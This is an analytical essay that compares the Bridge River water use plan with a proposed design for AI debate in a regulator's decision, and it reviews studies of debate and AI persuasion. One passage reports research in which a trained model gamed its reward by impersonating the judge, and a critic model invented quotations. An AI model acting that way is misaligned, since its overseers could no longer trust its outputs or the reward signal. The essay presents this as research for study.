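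The plan's results are hard to judge. By 2014, monitoring had found no clear improvement in rainbow trout, but a train derailment in 2005 had spilled 40,000 litres of caustic soda and killed many fish. *Evaluating the Outcome of the Cheakamus River Water Use Plan* (2024), a thesis, compares BC Hydro's documents with interviews. The documents suggest that the company met the plan's objectives, but participants hesitated to call it a success because of distrust, poor communication and unfinished work.

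### Two hypotheses about the Bridge River

The Bridge River's Terzaghi Dam diverts water to power stations in a neighboring valley. For about 40 years BC Hydro released no continuous flow below the dam, and the first few kilometers of riverbed were dry. After eight years of litigation and research, BC Hydro and the fisheries department settled out of court in 1998. BC Hydro had to release an average of 3 cubic meters per second until a water use plan replaced the settlement. Because BC Hydro was already required to release some water, the committee, which met from 1999 to 2001, had to consider how much it should release rather than whether it should release any.

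Each extra cubic meter of water released there reduced electricity generation, and nobody knew whether it would increase the number of fish. Failing, Horn and Higgins (2004), in *Using Expert Judgment and Stakeholder Values to Evaluate Adaptive Management Options*, describe how they and the committee approached the question. Biologists had two hypotheses. The first, "High Good", was that more water would cover more of the riverbed and support proportionately more young fish. The second, "Low Good", was that extra water would make the steep, narrow river too fast for young fish and change its temperature, so the habitat would get larger but worse. Earlier habitat studies had explained only about half of the variation in fish density, which was too little to show which hypothesis was right.

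Two senior biologists, one from the fisheries department and one from BC Hydro, supplied the forecasts. They first agreed on the relevant data and on predicting the total weight, or biomass, of young salmon and trout in the river each fall. Each then worked alone, giving a median and the 5th and 95th percentiles for releases of 1, 3, 6 and 9 cubic meters per second, once assuming High Good was true and once assuming Low Good was. Afterward they reviewed each other's approach and could revise their figures. Both were reluctant to give probabilities at first because they thought the numbers would look too precise, but they were more comfortable once they could give a range.

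With no release, the river held about 640 kilograms of young fish. Even if High Good was true, one expert gave less than a 5 per cent chance that a release of 9 would produce more than about 1,700 kilograms, which is less than three times the amount with no release. Some committee members had imagined ten times as much. If Low Good was true, the same expert expected biomass to peak at a release of 1 and fall steadily at higher releases.

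The other expert's forecasts were similar, and the analysts gave the two experts equal weight. Their employers had been on opposite sides of the lawsuit, so loyalty to their employers would probably have made their forecasts differ. But the two had worked closely together and thought about the river in much the same way. Failing and colleagues acknowledge that this may have understated the uncertainty, and that three to five experts would have been better.

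### Kilograms and dollars instead of utilities

The experts also gave the probability that each hypothesis was true and the probability that an experiment would identify it correctly. The analysts used these probabilities to calculate the value of information, as the prescription regulator did for its error rate, but they measured it in kilograms of fish.

An experiment that may give the wrong answer is worth less than a certain answer, and the same is true of a debate verdict. Some participants were surprised by how little this experiment was likely to add. They had implicitly assumed that it would give a clear answer, although biologists have trouble sampling fish in fast, cloudy water. A test at 9 was especially likely to mislead the participants.

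The analysts showed the committee a chart of each option's fish biomass and annual cost rather than use a utility function, which they thought would be unwieldy and hard for a committee to follow. A utility function would also have needed a price per kilogram of fish, and the members had not agreed on one. When the analysts asked early on how much extra biomass would justify the cost of a higher flow, the members' answers implied prices from $90 to $35,000 per kilogram. Most members found the question meaningless or mildly offensive.

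Later, when members compared actual flows, they unanimously rejected a release of 9, which would have cost about $1,400 per kilogram of fish. This supports the idea that people often construct their values while making a specific choice. But members also worried that so much water would harm wildlife and riverside plants, so their decision doesn't show that everyone valued a kilogram of fish at less than $1,400.

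Without a utility function, the analysts had no way to compare fish and money, so they had to assume that managers would eventually choose whichever flow produced the most fish, however much electricity generation was lost. But managers who cared about cost might ignore a result showing that a high flow was slightly better for fish, and the experiment would then be worth less than the calculation implied.

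### How the analysis changed the experiment

Among the fixed flows, a release of 1 had the highest expected biomass, the narrowest range of outcomes and the lowest cost. The experiment's expected biomass was slightly higher. The range with a 90 per cent chance of containing the resulting biomass was also higher for the experiment (800–1,400 kilograms) than for a fixed release of 1 (500–1,200 kilograms), because managers could choose a flow after seeing the experiment's results. The experiment was expected to cost $800,000 a year more than keeping the release at 3.

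In the original design, the result of each test determined the next flow. A good result at 6 would have led to a test at 9, and 1 might never have been tested. The analysis showed that 1 might be both the best flow for fish and the cheapest, so the committee changed the design to guarantee a test at 1.

The committee also postponed deciding whether to test a flow of 9, because the tests at 3, 1 and 6 would take 11 years, and the price of power, the evidence and people's priorities might change in that time. Together the two changes cut the program's expected cost from $4.9 million to $3.5 million. Before the experts gave their forecasts, regulators had refused to test anything below 3 and had insisted on flows of 9 or more.

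All the stakeholders preferred the revised experiment to a fixed flow. It had the highest expected biomass by the experts' combined estimates, so they could all support it without holding incompatible beliefs, as long as they thought the gain was worth the money. Their agreement might still look spurious, because those who expected more water to help and those who expected it to do harm could each hope that the tests would prove them right.

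### Twenty-six years of results

The committee wanted four-year tests at 3, 1 and 6. BC Hydro instead kept the release at 3 for 11 years and then at 6 for five. In 2016, problems with its dams and power stations forced it to release far more water for three years, with summer flows about four times as high as in the previous test. The release then returned to about 6. Biologists monitored the fish for 26 years, from four years before the first release until 2021.

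The experts had considered Low Good more likely, and the overall result resembled it more closely than High Good. Several of the more specific predictions behind it turned out to be wrong:

| Prediction under Low Good | Result |
|---|---|
| Total biomass peaks at a low flow and then declines | Correct, but the decline was less steep than predicted |
| The water is cooler from May to August | Cooler in spring, but warmer in summer |
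| The water is warmer in fall and early winter | Correct |
| Fish grow more slowly at higher flows | Fish were slightly heavier at higher flows, after allowing for crowding |
| Habitat is best at a release of about 1 | Not tested |

The experts were right about the total but partly wrong about the reasons. High flows seem to have reduced the number of young fish, perhaps by washing them downstream or damaging spawning beds, rather than by slowing their growth. A single case also can't show whether the experts' probabilities were well calibrated.

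The clearest evidence came from three years of unplanned, very high flows. Fish did about equally well at flows of 3 and 6, and their numbers fell sharply only during those three years. If BC Hydro's equipment had worked normally, the experiment might not have separated the hypotheses clearly. Fish numbers stayed low for at least three years after BC Hydro reduced the flow again.

Total biomass, a proxy for the health of the river, rose because fish quickly moved into the stretch that had been dry. But young Chinook salmon, which are important to First Nations, became less common during the first test and never recovered. Warmer water in the fall had probably made their eggs develop too fast. A committee that looked only at total biomass would have missed the decline in salmon.

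The committee had redesigned the experiment to include a test at 1, but BC Hydro never ran it. In 2011 a working group recommended going from 3 to 6 instead. According to Mattison and colleagues, local communities supported this, and the group wanted to learn more about how the river responded to flow. By then participants were considering more than fish and cost. *Science, Uncertainty, and Values in Ecological Restoration* (Failing, Gregory and Higgins, 2012) describes how the process took account of learning, cultural quality and stewardship.

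Those values could justify a higher flow even if it produced no more fish. The 2004 analysis found a release of 1 attractive because it compared biomass with cost. As people added other objectives, the case for that flow weakened, even if the forecast was accurate.

### The St’át’imc and the grievances left out

The Bridge River flows through the territory of the St’át’imc Nation. The Nation's representatives were observers at the committee's first meetings, trade-off discussions and final recommendation, and a separate group for the St’át’imc met seven times. The Nation was also negotiating with BC Hydro over past harm from its dams.

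The province had excluded such grievances from all the plans. Committees could change how BC Hydro operated a dam, but claims about its location or the land it had flooded had to go to separate negotiations. This kept the committees' task manageable, but it also meant they measured every option against a status quo that already included the flooding and the loss of traditional fisheries.

The committee finished its work in 2001, but the plan took effect only in 2011, mainly because BC Hydro, the province and the St’át’imc needed time to reach a settlement over past and future harm. BC Hydro's *Bridge River Power Development* (2011), the final plan, combines the committee's recommendations with later ones from the St’át’imc. The St’át’imc secured, among other things, a revised release schedule and an annual shutdown of one power station while young sockeye salmon migrate. A St’át’imc company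 also received the monitoring work. The studies listed in BC Hydro's *Bridge River Water Use Plan* include one on the river's spiritual and cultural value.

The late entry of First Nations also caused trouble on the Cheakamus. The First Nation there had no part in the decision on the interim flow, later supported the extra water, and then struggled with proposals to reduce it. Mattison and colleagues think earlier involvement would have made it clear that the flow was temporary.

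The St'át'imc joined the working group that recommended the release of 6, and then adopted structured decision making as a basis for other joint environmental decisions in their territory. Their choice to use the method again is stronger evidence of its value than the committee's consensus.

The unplanned high flows led to another settlement in 2019. According to St’át’imc's *JPF Mitigation Projects*, a joint body with three members from each side oversees a $10 million fund to repair or offset the damage. In 2022 its term was extended to 2032 to cover a ten-year interim flow strategy, so the search for a permanent flow has continued after the experiment ended.

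### How much the consensus shows

Much of the favorable evidence comes from people who took part. James Mattison was the comptroller of water rights while the committees developed the plans, and his coauthor Craig Orr sat on the Coquitlam committee. Lee Failing worked for Compass Resource Management, a consultancy that BC Hydro hired to analyze trade-offs and run committee meetings for its Stave River plan. Insiders know the details best and report several failures, but they also have reasons to think well of the process.

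A committee could reach consensus without finding the best plan, because members could support a plan simply for being better than the status quo. According to a 2004 review cited by Mattison and colleagues, this was why most First Nations didn't block agreement, despite doubts about the process. In the seven plans the review examined, the recommended flow was usually better for fish than the old one but not always the best available.

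The money also made agreement easier. Almost everyone on a committee could gain something, and the province compensated BC Hydro for much of what it lost. Electricity customers across the province eventually covered the cost, but each paid only a little. The US Department of Energy had no comparable way to make its decision attractive, because whichever state it chose would have to take the waste.

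The plans' benefit to fish is less certain. Mattison and colleagues accept that managing flows for fish alone might have produced more fish. They also warn that monitoring often compares conditions under a plan with those under the interim flow before it, rather than with the river before BC Hydro released any extra water.

The province always intended to review the plans, and those reviews are under way. A joint committee for the Alouette and Stave systems, formed in 2021, reached consensus on new recommendations in January 2025, according to BC Hydro's *Stave River Water Use Plan*. On the Coquitlam, a committee that includes the Kwikwetlem First Nation began meeting in March 2026 and hopes to agree by mid-to-late 2027. BC Hydro's *Coquitlam-Buntzen WUPOR-AFA Update* (2026) says members will ask whether the original plan delivered its intended benefits. The First Nation gave the other members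 a tour of the watershed and explained how the dam had affected its culture, but the review does not cover revenue sharing or changes to the dam.

The Cheakamus review has taken the longest. The comptroller wanted the review after five years, in 2011, but BC Hydro and an advisory committee postponed it to continue monitoring. BC Hydro's *Cheakamus system* reports that by September 2026 a new committee had worked for five years and was finalizing its recommendations. BC Hydro expects to complete its application for a revised order in 2027.

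## Running an AI policy debate in two parts

An AI debate could separate facts from values much as the Bridge River committee did. Nobody seems to have run one this way, so the procedure here is a proposed design based on decision analysts' practice.

| Step | Who acts | What passes on | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the frame | Stakeholders, with a neutral analyst | Options, objectives and a fixed range for each objective | They forget an objective or list a means as an end |
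| Choose the cruxes | The analyst, using rough weights | A short list of factual questions | The list misses an important question or hides a value in one |
| Debate the cruxes | Two AI debaters and a judge | A probability for each answer | The debaters exploit the judge's biases |
| Set the weights | A separate panel | Each member's weights | Someone manipulates the panel, or members exaggerate |
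| Draw the map | The analyst | The best option for each mix of beliefs and weights | The regulator ignores it or forgets what it leaves out |

One debater now argues that the system's error rate is high and the other that it is low, instead of arguing for or against approval. Each scores higher as the judge's probability moves toward its position. Making the judge care more about safety gains a debater nothing directly, because the judge supplies no weights. But a vivid story about one dead patient could still help a debater by making serious errors seem more common than they are.

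The judge reports a probability because the regulator needs to know more than which side won. A judge who puts the chance of a high error rate at 0.4 would have to declare the "low" side the winner, but with equal weights, the regulator should keep the present rules at any probability above 0.375.

### Finding factual questions to debate

AI models answer badly when the analyst asks them which factual questions the decision depends on. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) had models repeatedly forecast each of 59 basketball games and 15 other events, such as whether an airline would file for bankruptcy. They defined a crux as a question on which the forecasts disagreed and whose answer might have changed the conclusion. The cruxes that a model named in advance matched the real ones less often than they would have if shuffled at random. Extracting cruxes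 from one finished forecast worked better but still missed many. Comparing nine forecasts of a game in pairs typically found 28 cruxes.

The analyst should therefore have a model reason through the prescription decision many times and compare the results. This finds questions that the model answers differently from one run to the next, but it may miss important ones that the model always answers the same way. For example, if the model always assumes that clinics will keep their renewal staff, the risk of a breakdown after layoffs will never appear on the list. Stakeholders and outside experts should therefore be able to add questions.

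The analyst also has to check that each question is factual. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used several language models to extract the premises behind 1,943 conclusions in podcast interviews about AI, and to sort those premises into current facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values. Speakers left 42.5 per cent of their value premises unstated, compared with 9 per cent of the factual ones. Guests who disagreed about whether AI might cause human extinction mostly differed over causes and forecasts. Definitions and values mattered more in disagreements about AI companions. One guest cited measured reductions in loneliness, and another accepted the measurements but questioned whether comfort from an artificial partner counts as the good in question, which more data on loneliness would not have settled.

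A question's wording can also hide a value judgment. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) includes a prompt for a model to sort claims into fact, value and policy, with "Self-driving cars are safer than human drivers" as an example of fact. But two people with the same crash records could disagree about that claim if one cares more about pedestrians and the other about passengers. "Is the prescription system safe?" has the same problem. "Will it make more than 20 serious errors per 10,000 renewals in its first year?" is better, provided the stakeholders have already defined a serious error.

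### The prescription case from start to finish

Suppose the stakeholders settle on two objectives, safety and access. They fix the ranges at 20 to 120 injuries a year and one to nine days of waiting. The analyst finds that the error rate is the uncertainty most worth resolving. Two AI agents debate whether the rate is high, and the judge reports a probability of 0.3 that it is.

If *w* is the weight on safety and *p* the probability of a high error rate, approval is the better option when:

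w < (1 − p) / (1 + 0.4 × (1 − p))

The 0.4 is the safety score that approval loses even when the error rate is low. At p = 0.3, approval is best while safety's weight is below about 0.55. The map shows approval's lead over the present rules, in points of utility:

| Probability of a high rate | Safety weight 0.4 | Safety weight 0.5 | Safety weight 0.6 | Safety weight 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 35.6 | 22 | 8.4 | −5.2 |
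| 0.2 | 27.2 | 14 | 0.8 | −12.4 |
| 0.3 | 18.8 | 6 | −6.8 | −19.6 |
| 0.4 | 10.4 | −2 | −14.4 | −26.8 |
| 0.5 | 2 | −10 | −22 | −34 |

The five members of a separate panel weight safety at 0.35, 0.45, 0.5, 0.52 and 0.7. At the judge's probability, the first four favor approval and the last favors the present rules. The map shows that the member at 0.52 would switch if *p* rose above 0.34 and the member at 0.5 would switch if it rose above 0.375. Together, these two switches would create a majority for the present rules. A lower *p* could only add to the majority for approval, so if the regulator can run one more investigation, it should look for evidence that the error rate is worse than the judge thinks.

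The panel should submit its weights before anyone announces the probability. Otherwise, a member who wants approval could work out that any safety weight up to 0.54 would produce it. The US nuclear waste analysis had a similar safeguard.

### What experiments show about the factual half

People judge contested facts somewhat better after a debate. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 with skeptical ones. Participants judged whether specific claims about the disease were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer viral particles than surgical ones. In 448 sessions, two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o argued opposite sides for three rounds and answered the judge's questions. In another 448, a single copy argued for one side, which was wrong about half the time.

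Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a larger study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, with 507 people and ten little-known technologies. They selected participants so that about half began with a false belief about the technology. Each participant chose between two statements, read a debate or a conversation with a single adviser, and chose again. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in both studies.

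| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before single adviser | After single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, mainstream | 64.2 | 71.1 | 63.4 | 55.9 |
| COVID-19, skeptical | 62.0 | 69.0 | 59.3 | 64.3 |
| Little-known technologies | 41.3 | 57.6 | 51.3 | 48.8 |

In the COVID-19 study, debate raised accuracy by about seven points among both mainstream and skeptical judges. Rahman and colleagues emphasize a larger figure for mainstream judges, 15.2 points, but this is debate's lead over a single adviser, which made those judges less accurate. Among skeptics, debate's lead over the single adviser was 4.7 points and not significant. A single adviser was most dangerous when it was wrong and the judge had started out right, because the judge then gave up the correct answer about half the time.

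The improvement in the technology study was larger, but those judges began below chance. About 90 people individually judged the question their debate covered, so their final accuracy of 57.6 per cent is hard to distinguish from guessing, and it is just below the level of about 58 per cent at which a verdict on the error rate would start to be useful to the regulator. Combining judges helped, with accuracy rising from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent when Carro and colleagues took a vote among small groups, weighted by each person's confidence. Discussion among the judges after the debate added nothing, so the regulator could use several judges and have them report separately.

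The results for AI judges were mixed. Without assigned beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent after debate, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9, though the change was not quite significant. The small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5. Carro and colleagues suggest that the stronger models already knew many of the answers and had little to gain. In panels of copies of one model, judges tended to join the majority whether or not it was right, and requiring them to agree lowered accuracy. Rahman and colleagues are more optimistic about AI judges, since theirs reached 78.5 per cent after debate when given the profiles of human participants. But the COVID-19 claims may also have been in those models' training data, whereas no model can already know a new system's error rate.

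### Verdicts are not yet probabilities

None of these studies asked judges for a probability to use in a decision. Judges chose between two answers and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Rahman and colleagues scored that confidence with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and the result, where lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 with debate and 0.335 with the single adviser. Someone who always stated 50 per cent confidence would have scored 0.25. Debate improved the judges' answers, which were right 70 per cent of the time, but the judges would have scored better, about 0.21, by always stating 70 per cent confidence.

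Part of the trouble may be that judges didn't treat the scale as a probability. Before the debates, some rated their confidence below 40 per cent in an answer they had just picked from two. Confidence was still somewhat informative in the technology study, where judges were correct 75 per cent of the time when they were at least 85 per cent confident, compared with 61 per cent overall. A judge in a two-part debate would need practice on calibration questions, and the regulator would need to correct for overconfidence.

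No judge in these studies chose a policy, either. The researchers knew the correct answers, while the regulator's crux is a forecast about a system that nobody has yet used at scale. The theory is limited in a similar way. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, prove that a person who checks randomly chosen details of an AI's argument can keep the chance of accepting a false claim below a chosen level, even if they sometimes make mistakes. For example, if an agent cites 20 hospital reports and one doesn't support the agent's figure, checking ten at random has an even chance of finding it. But the proof covers only statements that are definitely true or false, such as "the reports support this figure", so it doesn't apply to a value judgment like "safety deserves half the weight".

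### What debaters learn when training rewards them

The debaters in the COVID-19 and technology studies had not trained to win debates. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model on mathematics problems, using a weaker judge model's verdicts as the reward. When the model only had to convince the judge of its own solution, it learned to cheat by writing text that impersonated the judge or a critic. By 30 per cent of the way through training, about 90 per cent of its solutions included such text. The judge's approval kept rising while accuracy fell.

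Adding a critic, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution, largely prevented this. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 without a critic and 77.3 when the correct answers determined the reward. It also stayed near its peak, which is valuable when there is no answer key for deciding when to stop training.

The critic was harder to control. Without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at length, so Kenton and colleagues limited it to 150 words. In some runs they told it to confirm correct solutions, but it still learned to quibble with them because attacking them brought more reward. With a weaker judge, it invented quotations. An instruction to "argue only about the facts" would probably fail in the same way if appeals to values helped a debater win. The regulator would have to penalize such appeals or remove them before the judge reads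 the transcript.

Debate doesn't always improve the reward signal. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested five pairs of models on programming and logic puzzles, without training any of them on the verdicts. A critic helped the judge tell right answers from wrong ones in three pairs. It made no difference in the other two, where the critic was no better than the judge at spotting errors and the judge checked fewer answers for itself once it had a critic. The critic's first statement provided nearly all the benefit, so a short debate may be enough for a judge who checks the debaters' claims.

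### Whether AI should argue about the weights

So far the AI agents have argued only about facts. They could also argue before the panel about how much safety matters, and they would probably be persuasive. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, analyzed 18,978 online conversations with 6,923 people. In most of them, an AI system or a human tried to change a participant's view of a British policy. Elite competitive debaters, who chose the issues and prepared for about eight hours each, moved agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more. In a separate experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral chat, AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence.

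The panel member who weights safety at 0.5 would need to change that weight by only about 0.05 to favor the present rules. That could happen if AI changed weights half as much as it changed these attitudes. The comparison is loose because Hackenburg and colleagues measured support for policies, which depends on beliefs as well as values. The AI systems' advantage was closely related to the number of checkable claims they made, about 37 per conversation, so people may have changed their minds about the facts while keeping the same values.

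The case for letting AI argue about weights is that argument informs values, since panel members may not have considered what their weights imply. An agent could point out how many extra injuries they are accepting in exchange for shorter waits, or describe the people who wait longest. Without hearing this, members could give weights they later regret. *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (2026) describes a prototype that presents users with a coherent opposing view to help them understand their own commitments better, without pushing them to agree. Whether it works has not yet been tested.

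The case against is that argument can also manipulate values, and nobody can detect this by checking the result against a correct answer. Even on factual matters, participants in the persuasion study barely noticed when their partner's claims were false, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Two opposing agents might correct each other's facts, but if one describes injuries vividly and the other describes waiting vividly, the panel's weights may depend on which agent describes its side better.

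*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) offers a middle position, in which AI may raise neglected questions and reveal agreement among views that people already hold, but never make judgments for them. In the prescription case, an AI system could explain the ranges, ask the swing questions and point out contradictions in a member's answers. No agent whose reward depends on the weights should address the panel. This rule seems safer until someone can measure the difference between informing and manipulating, but the panel may miss a good argument that only an advocate would think of. The rule also doesn't stop the system's maker or the doctors' association from lobbying members, perhaps with AI's help.

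The regulator could also limit AI to the length and speed of human messages. When Hackenburg and colleagues did this, AI lost its advantage over coached debaters, though it was still as persuasive as they were. Another precaution would be to ask members for their weights again some months later. Among people who answered a follow-up survey after five to ten months, those who had talked to AI had initially moved by 12.9 points, but only 1.9 points of that change remained. A delay would weaken the effect of good arguments too, so members should be able to reread the reasons they gave at the time.

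An experiment could test how much of this caution is necessary. Researchers could randomly assign people to hear AI arguments about the error rate, the weights, both or neither, then measure each person's probabilities and weights separately. Two searches of a large preprint archive found no experiment that separates facts from values this way, in AI debate or AI-assisted deliberation, though one may exist elsewhere. The podcast analysis by Koçak and colleagues comes closest, but it classifies what people said and doesn't test the effect of separating the two.

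### Who should supply the weights

The judge is a poor choice to set the utilities because it has just spent hours listening to two agents trying to influence it. Experts have no special standing on values, and officials may favor their own project. The people who would be injured or kept waiting have the strongest claim. The regulator could choose patients by lot, making sure to include some who live far from a clinic and some who take high-risk medicines.

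These patients are asked about values because they have a stake in the decision, although that stake would be a reason to distrust their forecasts. They might still exaggerate their weights. If the panel member who gave safety a weight of 0.7 had said 1, the average weight would have risen from 0.50 to 0.56 and reversed the decision, while the median would have stayed at 0.5. With two objectives, using the median gives the same result as a majority vote that takes the judge's probability as given, and nobody can change it by taking a more extreme position on the same side. With three or more objectives, there is usually no median member, so the regulator has to choose a rule for combining the weights.

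It should publish the individual weights as well. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that AI systems used in deliberation should keep real conflicts of values visible. Publishing only the median of 0.5 would hide the member whose weight is 0.7. That member may speak for patients who take the riskiest medicines, which would be a reason to look for an option that keeps doctors involved for those patients.

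The panel would advise the regulator, which has the legal authority to decide and is accountable for the result. If the regulator rejects the option that comes out best on the map, it should state which probability or weight it disagrees with, or what the map left out. The US Department of Energy did not clearly do either when it chose Hanford.
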